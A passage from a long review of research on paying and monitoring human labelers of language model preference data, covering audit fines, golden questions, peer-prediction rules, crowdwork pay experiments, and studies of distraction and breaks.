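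Raising the piece rate does not close this gap, because guesses and careful labels earn the same amount. At a rate of $2, guessing still saves 83 cents a label in a batch of fixed size. If the labeler can take on unlimited work, the higher rate makes guessing more tempting. An hour of guessing would bring in $120 and an hour of careful work $20, and the necessary fine would double to $67. Higher pay can still encourage care if careless labelers risk dismissal, because a well-paid labeler has more to lose.

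The fine also has to rise if the lazy option is better than a coin flip. In some labeling work, an AI system suggests an answer and the labeler is supposed to check it. A labeler who accepts the suggestion without reading it fails an audit only when the suggestion is wrong. In this example, the fine has to be $333 if the system is right 95% of the time and $1,667 if it is right 99% of the time. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) starts from a general version of this result by Bastani and Cachon, which is that the cost of buying any human effort with accuracy-based pay grows without limit as the AI system approaches perfect accuracy. The paper proposes planting "sentinel" tasks, so that the return on checking no longer depends on how often the AI system errs. If 5% of the items contained a deliberately wrong suggestion, and the company looked at the answers to all of those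 items, a fine of $17 would be enough however accurate the system was.

The example's least realistic assumption is that careful work never fails an audit. As the previous section showed, if a labeler and an expert each prefer output A with probability 0.8, they agree only 68% of the time, even when both are careful. Careful labels then fail 32% of audits, and guesses still fail 50%. The difference in failure rates falls from 50 percentage points to 18, so the fine has to rise to about $93.

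At that level, fines would cost a careful labeler an average of $1.48 a label, which is more than the label earns. To keep careful labelers, the company would have to raise the piece rate to $2.48. On average this costs the company nothing, since the extra $1.48 comes back in fines, but the labeler's pay would vary widely from batch to batch. A batch of 100 labels takes ten hours of careful work, and the company audits five of them. The labeler earns $248 if all five pass, but owes the company $30 if three fail. A fully careful labeler would owe money on about one batch in five.

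A labeler who cared only about average earnings would accept a risky contract that pays $100 on average as readily as a certain $100. Liu and colleagues show that with such a labeler, a company free to set any rewards and penalties could inspect a single label and still reach the first-best, the outcome it would get if it could observe effort directly. Real people would demand extra pay for the risk or refuse the job. The company can reduce the risk by inspecting more labels and attaching a smaller fine to each, so the cost of hidden effort depends largely on the number of inspections.

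### How many labels a company has to inspect

Liu and colleagues first ask how many labels an ideal inspector would need to tell a careful labeler from a careless one. The inspector can make two errors, which are to clear a careless labeler and to accuse a careful one. For any method of inspection, the probabilities of these errors add up to at least

½ × e^(−nD)

where n is the number of inspected labels and D is again a Kullback-Leibler divergence, this time between the two labelers' choices. If the two labelers choose in nearly the same way, D is close to zero and n has to be very large.

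The table applies this bound to two labelers, one who is always careful and one who is careful on 80% of items. The last column gives the smallest number of labels that could bring the sum of the two error probabilities down to 10%, if all the pairs were equally clear.

| Always careful (η = 1) picks A | Careful on 80% of items (η = 0.8) picks A | Minimum number of inspected labels |
|---|---|---|
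| 99% | 89% | 10 |
| 75% | 70% | 250 |
| 55% | 54% | 8,000 |

Careless labeling is hard to detect when two outputs are close in quality. If careful labelers would split 55 to 45 on a pair, replacing a fifth of their choices with coin flips shifts the expected split only to 54 to 46. When one output is clearly better, a careful labeler almost never picks the worse one, so each such choice is strong evidence of carelessness.

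Liu and colleagues examined four preference datasets. In three of them (PKU, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback), most pairs are close, and it took roughly 100 to 500 inspected labels per labeler to bring the combined error down to a reasonable level. The fourth, Skywork, consists mostly of clear pairs and needed far fewer. The calculation assumes an inspector who knows the true share of people who prefer each output, which no real expert does. Liu and colleagues took these shares from the datasets or estimated them with reward models. If careless labels had already pulled the shares toward one half, the pairs would look closer than they are and the calculation would overstate the number of inspections needed.

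If a labeler produces 1,000 labels a week, a weekly check would require experts to inspect a few hundred of them. Liu and colleagues remark that a company able to afford this could have the experts do the labeling, but would then need a way to check the experts.

Their alternative is the repeated-item test from the previous section. Both kinds of check have a pass rate of the form 1/2 + cη/2, where c measures how strongly the result depends on care. For repeated items, c is 1 − δ, where δ is the labeler's own instability, so c is 0.9 when δ is 0.1. For expert checks, c is the average of 4(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2), where p and q are the probabilities that a careful labeler and the expert pick A, so c is 0.36 when p and q are both 0.8. One inspected label provides c²/(1 − c²η²) of information about η. With these values of c and a labeler with η = 0.9, one repeated item provides about as much information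 as sixteen expert checks.

Repeated items work better than expert checks whenever 1 − δ is greater than the expert's c, which is likely when the pairs are close or people's tastes differ. Expert checks can work better when the pairs are clear and the expert shares the labeler's views. Careful people are more likely to change their answers on close pairs, but repeated items would still work better there. On pairs that split 55 to 45, the expert's c is only 0.01, while c for repeated items would be 0.5 even if careful labelers guessed on half of their second answers.

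However, paying labelers for consistency also rewards shortcuts. A labeler who always chooses the longer answer passes every repeat check, so one who learns that repeats affect pay has a reason to switch from random clicking to this more harmful habit.

### Bonuses, linear pay and the pass mark

After choosing a check, the company has to decide how the result determines pay. Liu and colleagues compare two simple rules. A binary contract pays a base amount plus a fixed bonus if the labeler's score reaches a pass mark. A linear contract pays in proportion to the score, so each additional passed item adds the same amount. The fines in the piece-rate example are a linear contract. For each rule, they calculate how fast the gap between the second-best and the first-best shrinks as the number of inspected labels, n, grows.

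When a labeler knows the pass mark for a bonus, adding more golden questions can weaken the incentive to keep up effort. Suppose the company pays a bonus for getting at least 85% of the golden questions right, which is the average score at η = 0.7. A labeler at η = 0.9 averages 95%, and would average 90% after slipping to η = 0.8. With 20 golden questions, slipping would lower the chance of the bonus from 98% to 87%. With 100 questions, the chance would fall from almost 100% to 96%. With 500, the bonus would be almost certain at either level.

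A longer test measures effort more accurately, but it gives labelers well above the pass mark less reason to stay there. They reduce their effort until the risk of missing the bonus outweighs the effort they save. The company can anticipate this and move the pass mark close to the level it wants, but then even labelers who work at that level will sometimes miss the bonus.

Liu and colleagues calculate how often the labeler fails. Plotted against η, the gain from slightly more care is a bell curve centered on the mark. As n grows, the curve's width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and its height grows in proportion to √n. The labeler chooses the point above the mark where the gain from slightly more care has fallen to equal its cost. This point is above the mark by a distance of order √(log n / n), and the chance of failing from there is of order 1/√(n log n). A risk-averse labeler wants compensation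 for that chance, so the gap shrinks at the same rate.

Under a linear contract, pay depends on an average over n items. The variance of that average is proportional to 1/n, so the gap is also of order 1/n, and Liu and colleagues prove that no contract achieves a faster rate. Going from 100 to 400 inspected labels cuts the gap to a quarter of its original size under linear pay and to about 44% with a bonus. These figures show how fast each gap shrinks, not how large it is, so a bonus could still be the better rule at a particular n.

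In the piece-rate example, a careful labeler's earnings average $100 with a standard deviation of $97 when the company audits five labels in a batch of 100. With 25 expert checks and a smaller fine for each failure, the standard deviation is $43. With 25 repeated items and δ = 0.1, it is $8. A company that can't improve its checks can therefore partly compensate by adding more of them, and vice versa.

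Liu and colleagues point out in their paper on golden questions that linear pay gives the company less control over the level of effort, a drawback that the rate doesn't reflect. In the piece-rate example, every careful label costs the labeler the same 83 cents, so a linear reward slightly below that amount produces no care and one slightly above it produces full care. To get 90% of labels done carefully, the company would need to know exactly how the labeler's costs rise with effort. A large enough bonus keeps the labeler near the pass mark even if the company slightly misjudges those costs.

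Earlier work by Frick and colleagues (2023) was more favorable to bonuses. According to Liu and colleagues, Frick and colleagues found that the gap under a pass-or-fail bonus shrinks exponentially with n, and that no other contract does better. If 100 inspections cut the gap to a tenth, another 100 would cut it to about a hundredth. The two results differ because Frick and colleagues let the worker choose only from a fixed list of effort levels. Suppose a labeler could read only 60% or 95% of the items. The company could set the pass mark between the two, and with more inspections it would soon almost never mistake one level for the other. A labeler who can choose any level could read 94% or 93% instead, and no number of inspections separates neighboring levels that cleanly.

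Adding more levels to the list doesn't make the exponential result practical. If the levels are a distance r apart, the gap shrinks like e^(−kr²n) for some constant k. With steps of one percentage point, r² is 0.0001, so n must be about 10,000 before the exponential makes much difference. The slower rates are more realistic because a labeler can always skip one more item.

### An experiment with golden questions

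Golden questions avoid most of the disagreement that weakens expert checks. To find them, Liu and colleagues propose selecting the pairs on which a reward model is most certain, then having experts screen the selection. They tested the first step on six preference datasets. In most of the datasets, among the tenth of pairs on which the model was most certain, the response it scored higher matched the recorded choice more than 90% of the time.

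They then recruited 90 people on Prolific, a website where researchers hire paid participants. Each person chose the safer answer in each of nine pairs. Two of the pairs were golden questions. The other seven also had fairly clear answers, so the researchers could score them to measure ordinary work. Everyone received £1 and could earn another £0.50 by getting both golden questions right. For 45 people, the golden questions looked like all the others. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added line that identified the item as an attention check and gave the answer to select.

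Among people given the disguised golden questions, those who got both right scored 92.2% on the seven ordinary items, and those who missed at least one scored 81.1%. Among people given the obvious checks, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The gap was 11 points with the disguised questions and 7 with the obvious ones, as one would expect if some people pay attention only when they notice a test.

However, the difference between 11 and 7 is weak evidence. Each person answered only seven scored items. Even with the most favorable split, in which half of each group passed the check and half failed it, the standard error of that four-point difference would be about five points.

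The experiment also can't show whether the money made anyone more careful, because everyone could earn the same bonus. It does show that a disguised question can help identify people who are doing good work. The incentive was also weak, because someone who guesses on two golden questions has a one-in-four chance of the bonus. Liu and colleagues recommend using between a few tens and a hundred such questions, partly because labelers can defeat a small set. They cite earlier work showing that golden questions are vulnerable to collusion among labelers.

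### Paying labelers to agree

Where no answer is clearly right, a company can compare labelers with one another. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed peer prediction, which pays people according to how well their reports predict someone else's. In the simplest case, this is a bonus for matching. Suppose two careful labelers agree on 68% of pairs, while a guesser matches a careful labeler half the time. In the piece-rate example, a bonus of $4.63 per match would make up for the 83 cents of extra effort. The company could recover the cost by lowering the base pay.

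A plain bonus for matching another labeler fails when one answer is more popular from the start. Suppose most people prefer the answer from a well-known chatbot. A labeler who reads both answers and prefers the other may still expect the next labeler to choose the well-known one, so the bonus would reward lying. Miller and colleagues avoid this by treating each label as a forecast. If people who prefer the less popular answer should expect 60% of others to disagree with them, the system treats their label as a forecast of 60% disagreement. It then pays them by a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters earn most on average by reporting what they believe. A labeler who lies would be submitting a forecast they think is wrong, and so should expect to earn less. To set the forecasts, the company has to know how well one person's judgment predicts another's.

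Honesty is then a Nash equilibrium, which means that nobody gains by deviating as long as everyone else is honest. It is seldom the only equilibrium. If all labelers click the left-hand answer, they match every time and collect every bonus in a sixth of the time. They don't need to communicate to do this, because the left-hand answer is an obvious choice.

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, treat each person's accuracy as dependent on how much effort they choose to make. Their system rewards only informative agreement, by paying two labelers for how often their labels match on the same item minus how often they match on different items. Two people who always click on the left match 100% of the time in both cases, and two who flip coins match half the time in both, so neither pair earns anything. If the better answer is on the left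 half the time, careful labelers match on 68% of shared items and 50% of different ones, and are paid for the 18-point difference.

Under this rule, honest effort is the best-paid equilibrium if labelers have nothing else to coordinate on, but language model outputs offer other features, such as length. If all labelers pick the longer answer, they agree on 100% of shared items but only 50% of the time on different items, because the longer answer appears on either side equally often. They are therefore paid for the 50-point difference, nearly three times as much as careful labelers earn, and do less work. Subtracting chance agreement removes the reward for habits that ignore the item, but increases the relative reward for shortcuts based on a visible feature of it.

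Methods that compare matches across items assume that all the items look alike before anyone judges them, which is doubtful when every pair contains different outputs. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) instead uses a pattern in the comparisons. If A is better than B, then a third output C is more likely to beat B than to beat A. The method therefore pays a labeler who prefers A to B more if a second person prefers C to B, and less if a third person prefers C to A. If everyone always favors the first-named output, the two adjustments cancel. But labelers who rank outputs by length fit the pattern perfectly, so this method doesn't stop them either.

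Most proofs about peer prediction also concern average pay, which is enough only for people who don't mind risk. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) looks for rules under which honesty improves the whole range of possible payments, so that honesty also benefits labelers who are risk-averse or working toward a bonus. To compare rules, the paper simulates a labeler who reduces effort from 100% to 80% and measures how far the average score falls relative to its random variation. It also calculates the smallest payment needed to induce a given level of effort. Rules that produce a larger relative fall require smaller payments, for the same reason that more informative checks reduce the gap in Liu and colleagues' model.

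The survey *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a 2014 experiment by Gao and others which suggests that the danger of collusion is real. Workers recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk played a simple peer-prediction game that showed them what each combination of reports would pay. They soon began to coordinate on false reports that paid more than the truth. People with no incentive to be honest answered more truthfully than people under peer prediction. Because the game displayed the earnings, it made coordination easier than in most labeling work. But telling the truth in the game took no effort, while labelers who settle on a false answer also save themselves five minutes of reading per item.

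## Experiments on pay and motivation

In the models of the previous section, a labeler whose pay does not depend on a check does best by making no effort. Most real workers make some effort anyway. In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, Chandler and Kapelner (2012) paid people a few cents an image to mark objects in pictures, and warned some of them that nobody would record the results. Those people still marked 88% of the objects, compared with 90% in a group that received no warning. The experiments therefore measure how much more care an employer can get by changing the terms of the work.

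Most of these experiments took place on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where employers post small tasks for a fixed fee. An employer who dislikes the work can reject it, in which case the worker earns nothing for the task and their approval rating falls. A pay rise therefore also gives the worker more to lose from a rejection. To find out what improves quality, researchers have to separate the effect of the amount of pay from the effects of the conditions attached to it and the worker's belief that someone will check the work.

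### The amount of pay

In 2009, Mason and Watts ran two experiments on Mechanical Turk and found that higher pay led people to do more work but not better work. They attribute this to anchoring, in which people who earned more also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no better rewarded than people who earned less. Several other studies from around that time also found that higher pay did not improve quality.

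Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, found that paying workers more can improve the quality of their work. They had 1,000 workers proofread articles of 500 to 700 words, each with 20 inserted spelling errors. Everyone could earn a base payment of $0.50. After accepting the task, some workers learned that they would all receive another $1 regardless of how many errors they found. These workers found 1.3 more errors on average than those who got only the base payment. In another task, workers judged whether the images in each of 20 pairs were identical. Workers paid a flat fee of $1.50 gave more correct answers than those paid a flat fee of $0.50.

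To explain the conflict with earlier results, Ho and colleagues assume that workers are unsure how good their work has to be. A worker chooses the quality q that gives the highest value of

p × P(base | q) + b × P(bonus | q) − c(q)

Here p is the base payment, b is the bonus, and c(q) is the cost of the effort. The two probabilities are the worker's own guesses of the chance that work of quality q will earn each payment. Suppose a worker thinks a second reading would raise the chance of acceptance from 80% to 95%. The second reading is then worth 7.5 cents to the worker if the base payment is $0.50, and 22.5 cents if it is $1.50. If the worker is sure that any honest attempt will pass, the second reading is worth nothing at either rate. Many of the earlier experiments used easy tasks, or gave instructions that may have shown workers how much effort was enough, so higher pay had little room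 to improve the work.

This account doesn't fit all of the paper's numbers. Ho and colleagues promised half of the proofreaders that they would get the base payment if they found at least one error. If higher pay works only by giving workers more to lose from rejection, an extra dollar should have had little effect on this group. Yet the reported differences imply that those in the group who received the extra dollar found about 1.5 more errors than those who didn't, which is about the same gain as among workers without the promise. The paper's planned comparisons don't test this difference, so it could be partly due to chance. Some workers may also have distrusted the promise, or people may do better work for an employer who treats them generously.

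An earlier experiment by Gilchrist and others supports the idea of generosity. On oDesk, a website for longer jobs, people who accepted work at $3 an hour and then received an unexpected raise to $4 did better work than people hired at a fixed wage of either $3 or $4. Ho and colleagues tested for the same effect in their image task by telling one group about the extra dollar only after they had accepted. This group did no better than the group that knew about the higher fee in advance. The result is evidence against an effect of surprise, at least in a task of a few minutes. It is not evidence against an effect of generosity, because both groups were well paid by the site's standards.

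Mechanical Turk workers surveyed in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) reported putting more effort into a task when either the ordinary pay or the bonus is higher. One respondent added that very high rates make people rush to finish as many items as possible before other workers take the rest. These are self-reports, and workers have an obvious reason to tell researchers that higher pay gets better work. The remark about rushing is more credible because it runs against the respondent's interest. It also matches the piece-rate example in the previous section, where a higher rate could make guessing more tempting.

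### Bonuses for quality

A bonus that depends on quality can achieve the same improvement for less money. A third group of proofreaders in Ho and colleagues' experiment could earn the extra $1 only by finding at least 75% of the errors that other workers found. They too found 1.3 more errors than the group with no bonus. Their pay averaged $0.97, so just under half of them earned the bonus, while everyone in the group with the unconditional bonus received $1.50. In the image task, a $1 bonus for getting 80% of the pairs right led to better work than any other payment, including the flat $1.50.

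The size of the bonus matters up to a point. In a follow-up with 451 proofreaders, a bonus of 5 cents had little or no effect. Between no bonus and $1, a $1 increase was associated with 1.4 more errors found, but the step from 50 cents to $1 added only a little. Ho and colleagues use this pattern to explain why two earlier studies found little or no effect from bonuses. Shaw and others compared fourteen incentive schemes and saw little difference in quality, but their bonuses were only 3 cents on a base of 30 cents. Of their four schemes that tied pay to performance, only a penalty for disagreeing with other workers gave results significantly different from ordinary pay. Yin and others found that the size of a bonus made no difference, but even their smallest bonus was four times the base payment, and they had no group without a bonus.

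Few employers are likely to know the useful range for their own task. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of 88 papers on how people make decisions with AI assistance, finds that 41 mention only a base payment. Researchers who offer a bonus usually set the maximum by rule of thumb.

The unit of payment also matters. Mason and Watts found that paying workers for completing a set amount of work (a quota) produced better work for less money than an equivalent piece rate. A piece rate pays for every additional item, so workers always have a reason to hurry to the next one.

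Bonuses can't improve work that doesn't get better with effort. Ho and colleagues tested quality bonuses on four tasks and compared the results with how strongly quality correlated with time spent in the control group.

| Task | Workers | Gain with each extra minute | Effect of a $1 bonus for quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding 20 spelling errors | 1,000 | 0.42 errors | 1.3 more errors found |
| Comparing 20 pairs of images | 800 | 0.17 pairs | More correct answers than under any other payment |
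| Copying out handwriting | 220 | No significant gain | No significant effect |
| Transcribing accented speech | 400 | No significant gain | No significant effect |

The two failures probably have different causes. Workers on ordinary pay already copied 95% of the handwritten words correctly, which left little room for the bonus to help. On the harder of the two handwriting samples, the bonus may have raised accuracy from 92.3% to 93.5%. Workers transcribing speech got only 75% of the words right, but they apparently could not make out the accents however hard they tried. Camerer and Hogarth's analysis of 74 papers had found the same pattern in laboratory experiments, where payment for performance helped when trying harder could improve the result.

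Ho and colleagues suggest that employers first run a small pilot with flat pay to see whether people who take longer do better work. The pilot costs little but isn't conclusive, because people who take longer may be more conscientious to begin with. In that case, paying a hasty worker to slow down would help less than the pilot would indicate.

Workers also have to know what the employer counts as good work. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) asked 307 people to judge from 100 photographs of building entrances whether each entrance was accessible to wheelchair users. One group received detailed rules, such as a maximum doorstep height and a requirement that ramps have handrails. Another received less complete rules, and a third received only the general standard that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help. Half of the workers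 in each group could earn a £3 bonus on top of their £4.50 base pay if they were right on at least eight of ten answers that the researchers picked at random afterward.

The bonus raised accuracy from 78.2% to 80.1%, and workers who could earn it spent 27% longer on each photograph. The instructions made a much larger difference. Accuracy was 85.6% with detailed rules, 76.8% with incomplete rules and 74.9% with the general standard. The bonus had a statistically significant effect only among workers with detailed rules. That pattern could be due to chance, but the bonus may plausibly have worked better for them because the researchers had written the answer key from the detailed rules. Someone who had never read that a ramp needs a handrail could study the photograph for another minute and still give the "wrong" answer. For the same reason, part of the accuracy gap between the instruction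 groups comes from knowing the rules behind the answer key rather than from taking more care.

### The belief that someone will check

Promising workers payment for finding one error made their proofreading worse. Among workers with no chance of a bonus, those who received the promise found 1.5 fewer errors than those who did not. Among workers given the unconditional dollar, those who received the promise found 1.3 fewer. The promise made no significant difference to workers offered the quality bonus, who already had a clear standard to meet. Ho and colleagues conclude that ordinary pay on Mechanical Turk works partly like a quality bonus because workers assume that an employer might reject poor work, a fear that the promise partly removed.

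A second comparison shows that the effect of a bonus depends on what workers believe about the target. Ho and colleagues offered one group of proofreaders $1 for finding at least five errors and another group $1 for finding at least 25% of the errors that other workers found. Each article had 20 errors, so the two targets were practically the same. But workers didn't know how many errors there were, and those with the percentage target found 1.9 more than those with the target of five. They also found 1.1 more than workers without a bonus, which implies that the group with the target of five found about 0.8 fewer than workers without a bonus. The paper doesn't test this small difference. If it is real, a large bonus for an easy, precisely stated target can lead to less careful work than no bonus. Workers with the target of five read as far into the article as the others, so they didn't simply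 stop at the fifth error, but they may have read less closely.

Setting the threshold for a bonus too high doesn't help either. In the same experiment, workers who could earn a bonus only by finding every error that others had found did not do statistically significantly better than workers without a bonus. Some may have decided that they couldn't earn the bonus.

Chandler and Kapelner provide the most direct evidence on how people work when they think nobody will look at the results. They hired 2,471 people in the United States and India to mark cells in medical images. Each image contained 90 cells and took about five minutes. The first image paid 10 cents, and the pay fell by one cent per image to 2 cents. Workers could stop whenever they liked. One group received only the instructions, which called the cells "objects of interest". A second group received the same instructions and was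 also told that the researchers would discard their work.

The second group did about as many images as the first but did them less precisely. The share of cells they marked within two pixels of the center was about 7 percentage points lower per image. If each worker counts equally, however many images they did, the gap is only about 4 points (61% against 65%). The larger figure is the relevant one for a dataset, because people who label more images also contribute more of the errors. The true effect may be even larger, because more people in the second group left before completing an image, and those who left would probably have done the least careful work.

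Chandler and Kapelner designed the warning to make the task feel pointless. But in a survey at the end, workers who had received it rated the task no less meaningful than workers who hadn't. This suggests that the warning made people less careful mainly because they learned from it that no one would check their work, which is also Chandler and Kapelner's explanation. However, the survey included only people who finished, and those who found the task most pointless may already have quit.

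### Purpose and the crowding-out debate

A third group in the same experiment watched a video that thanked them, told them they were marking cancerous tumor cells, and explained that researchers had more images than they could label themselves. In this group, 81% of people completed at least one image, compared with 76% of those who heard no explanation, and 46% completed five or more, compared with 37%. They also worked for slightly less, an average of $1.34 an hour instead of $1.41. Their accuracy was less than one percentage point higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among Americans alone, the difference was about 4 points, which was borderline statistically significant. Explaining the purpose led more people to start and keep working, but it didn't clearly make them more careful.

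Some psychologists warn that payment can displace a person's own reasons for doing something well, such as interest, pride or a sense of responsibility. This is called the crowding-out hypothesis. The best-known evidence for it is a 2000 experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini, summarized by Ho and colleagues, in which college students answered fifty questions from IQ tests. Students offered a large enough bonus for correct answers did better than students offered none, but students offered a very small bonus did worse.

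Laux and colleagues describe a theoretical dispute over how rewards affect people's interest in the work itself. Self-determination theory holds that rewards can motivate people but reduce that interest. This should do little harm on dull tasks, because few people have much interest in them to lose. Reinforcement theory and expectancy theory hold that the motivation from rewards adds to the motivation from interest. Analyses that pool many studies agree that financial incentives improve performance on dull work but disagree about interesting work.

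The online experiments provide little evidence of crowding out. If a token payment offended workers or made them lose interest, workers offered a 5-cent bonus should have proofread worse than those offered none. Ho and colleagues found that the bonus had little or no effect, and the 3-cent bonuses that Shaw and others offered also made little difference. But these are weak tests of the hypothesis, because all of the workers had already agreed to work for money. The bonuses slightly raised their pay rather than turning an unpaid activity into a paid one, so if payment had displaced some inner motive, it would have done so before the experiments began.

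Pay evidently had not displaced all of the workers' motivation to serve a good purpose, since the cancer video changed how long they worked even when they earned a few cents an image. But Chandler and Kapelner varied only the purpose. Researchers would have to vary both the pay and the purpose to test whether money weakens this motivation, and see whether the purpose matters less at higher pay.

Comparisons between volunteers and paid workers are closer to the original question but harder to interpret. *Volunteering Versus Work for Pay* examines how volunteers and people on several pay schemes perform a difficult real-world task, and concludes that employers can use financial incentives to trade quality for speed. Workers who earn more by finishing sooner have a reason to hurry whether or not the work still interests them, which would explain a loss of quality more simply than crowding out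 does. Volunteers probably also differ from people who take a task for money. The false reports in the peer-prediction game of the previous section are no clearer evidence of crowding out, because the game paid more for a coordinated lie.

In preference labeling, the crowding-out hypothesis matters most when people have some interest in the result. Laux and colleagues assume that sorting photographs of entrances is too dull for crowding out to arise, and the same is probably true of a labeler's two-hundredth comparison of shopping advice. But a doctor comparing answers about her own specialty may have an interest that pay could crowd out, as may a chatbot user who chooses between two replies without pay. Paying such users a cent per choice would come close to repeating Gneezy and Rustichini's experiment.

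### From right answers to preferences

No published experiment from 2024 to 2026 appears to have varied pay or bonuses for people who compare language model outputs. The golden-question experiment by Liu and colleagues is the closest, but it offered everyone the same bonus. Any claim about how pay affects preference labels therefore rests on experiments with other tasks, nearly all of which had right answers.

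How well these results apply to comparisons of two answers depends on whether effort improves the label, which varies by item. If one answer contains a wrong date that the labeler could look up, a few more minutes produce a better label, as in proofreading. If only a cardiologist would notice the flaw, an ordinary labeler is like the worker listening to an accent they can't follow, and a bonus may lead them to spend longer but does little to improve the label. If both answers are sound and differ only in tone, more thought may make the labeler's choice more stable, but there is no answer key against which to check whether the choice improved. The closest precedent is an early experiment by Harris, mentioned by Ho and colleagues, in which workers judged the relevance of résumés. Performance bonuses improved their judgments and led them to spend more time.

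A developer could run the pilot that Ho and colleagues recommend, but it requires a measure of quality, and golden questions provide one only for the easiest items. Liu and colleagues' participants who passed the disguised golden questions got 92% of the other clear items right, close to the level at which bonuses stopped helping with handwriting. A bonus might therefore lead labelers to read difficult answers much more closely but hardly change their scores on golden questions. It might also lead them to read less closely, as the target of five errors seems to have done with the proofreaders. Labelers who discover that only obvious items affect their pay may read just closely enough to get those right.

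The results on instructions are also relevant, because "choose the better answer" is a general standard and not a rule. Detailed rules would probably make labelers more consistent and give the developer something definite to pay a bonus for. But whether an entrance meets a building code is a question of fact, while a rule that shorter answers are better would settle a question of taste that the developer wanted labelers to answer. The labels would be easier to check but would contain less information about what people prefer. Casper and colleagues' warning about instructions also applies, since a poorly chosen rule pushes every labeler's errors in the same direction.

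The mixture model gives a rough estimate of how much an ordinary bonus might be worth. If careful workers in the wheelchair experiment judged 90% of the photographs correctly and all other answers were coin flips, the rise in accuracy from 78.2% to 80.1% would correspond to a rise in the commitment level η from about 0.70 to 0.75. Because the number of labels needed to settle a close comparison is proportional to 1/η², the developer could get the same precision without a bonus by buying about 14% more labels. At a base payment of £4.50, this would cost about 63p for each worker's batch. A worker who is right 80% of the time has a 68% chance of getting eight or more out of ten, so the bonus would cost about £2 per worker on average. On these assumptions, buying extra labels is the cheaper way to find out which answer people prefer, but it would not correct the shrunken reward gap. Laux and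 colleagues also note that a smaller bonus might have worked as well.

The effect of expecting a check should carry over more easily, because it depends on what labelers believe and not on how accurately the company can judge them. Labelers who think someone may read their choices have a reason to make choices they can defend, even where there is no right answer. But the experiments were too short to show how long such a belief lasts. The wheelchair task took less than five minutes and Ho and colleagues' tasks took about nine, and most workers did them once, for an employer they knew nothing about. Someone who labels for the same company for months learns how often anyone objects to a careless answer. They also learn whether the company pays what it promises, which was the main concern about bonuses among the Mechanical Turk workers surveyed in 2023. The same bonus could therefore have quite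 different effects at companies with different payment records.

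## Studies of interruption, fatigue and time pressure

Even well-paid labelers who expect their work to be checked can lose track of an answer when interrupted, or tire after two hundred comparisons. Interruptions, fatigue and time pressure can slow labelers down, make their choices more random, or make them rely more on cues such as an answer's length or position. Slower work takes more time or money but doesn't necessarily change the labels. Random choices shrink the differences between learned rewards, and relying on length can reverse which answer gets the higher reward. Few studies measure more than one of these effects, and some measure only behavior that may be harmless, such as switching windows.

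### Switching away from the task

Gould, Cox and Brumby (2013) recorded how often 22 people left an online data-entry task in which they copied values from prescriptions into a form. The software logged each time the browser window lost focus. During the main part of the experiment, which took 32 minutes on average, people switched away a median of 6 times and a mean of 12 times. Nine people never switched, and one switched 86 times. Switches lasted 16 seconds on average, so a person who switched 12 times was away for about three minutes, or a tenth of the session.

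The researchers had told everyone that leaving the task would reduce their pay, although they paid everyone the same. They were surprised that the threat had so little effect, but they had no comparison group that wasn't threatened, and people might have switched even more without the threat. The software couldn't detect someone looking at a phone or talking. The paper doesn't report how switching affected accuracy.

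In a larger paper, *Diminished control in crowdsourcing* (2016), the same researchers found that crowd workers switched to other tasks every five minutes on average. They saw "indications" that more frequent switching made performance worse. This link is hard to interpret when workers decide when to switch, because bored or careless people may both switch more and work less accurately. The researchers also tested a prompt to stay focused, which appeared only after the software detected multitasking. It reduced switching and, unlike ordinary attention checks, took no time from focused workers.

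Employers can cause interruptions too. Some interfaces lock the screen for a few seconds to make people check their work. The title of Gould, Cox and Brumby (2015), *Task Lockouts Induce Crowdworkers to Switch to Other Activities*, indicates that workers may do something else during the wait. Labelers forced to pause before each choice therefore might not spend the pause reading.

The best evidence on whether a distracting place makes people less attentive comes from a randomized experiment in *Is There a Cost to Convenience?* (Clifford and Jerit, 2014). Clifford and Jerit assigned 435 politics students to answer the same questionnaire for course credit, either in a supervised computer laboratory or online, wherever and whenever they liked within the same five days.

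| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Used a cell phone | 9% | 21% |
| Browsed the internet | 1% | 11% |
| Talked with someone | 2% | 21% |
| Followed an instruction hidden in a question | 70% | 68% |
| Recalled a politician's party after 13 questions | 51% | 61% |

Students at home reported far more distraction and slightly less attention, but they did about as well on the attention checks. They did better on the question about the politician's party and on political knowledge, with 6.4 correct answers out of 8 instead of 5.9. Clifford and Jerit attribute this to students looking up the answers. Part of their evidence is that knowledge was less closely related to interest in politics in the online group. Looking up answers spoils a knowledge test, but developers want labelers to do it when judging whether an answer is true.

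This result doesn't rule out a moderate harm. With about 200 students in each group, the difference in how often they noticed hidden instructions is uncertain by roughly nine percentage points either way, so a true fall of five points could easily go undetected. Noticing an instruction is also easier than comparing two long answers, where an interruption may make the labeler forget the first one. Clifford and Jerit also randomly assigned where students took part, not whether they were distracted.

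No published experiment appears to have interrupted people at random while they compared language model outputs, so the evidence that distraction damages preference labels comes from other tasks or from people who chose their own distractions. Such an experiment would not need to be very large. If interruptions lowered the commitment level η from 0.8 to 0.7, the success rate on golden questions would fall from 90% to 85% under the mixture model. An 80% chance of a statistically significant result would require roughly 700 golden answers in each group, and somewhat more because answers from the same person are correlated.

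Such an experiment could also show whether interrupted labelers guess at random or pick the longer answer. If they guessed at random on 30% of items, they would be wrong 15% of the time, whether the better answer was longer or shorter. If they picked the longer answer on those items instead, they would be wrong 30% of the time when the shorter answer was better and almost never when the longer one was.

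### Breaks and the order of tasks

Employers could also try to prevent lapses by giving workers breaks. In *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2013), Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues gave 270 Mechanical Turk workers at least an hour of work on one of three tasks. Some workers got no breaks, some got breaks with a comic to read, and some got breaks with a game in which they could gamble part of their earnings at fair odds. Workers could leave at any time, and the researchers counted how many items they completed.

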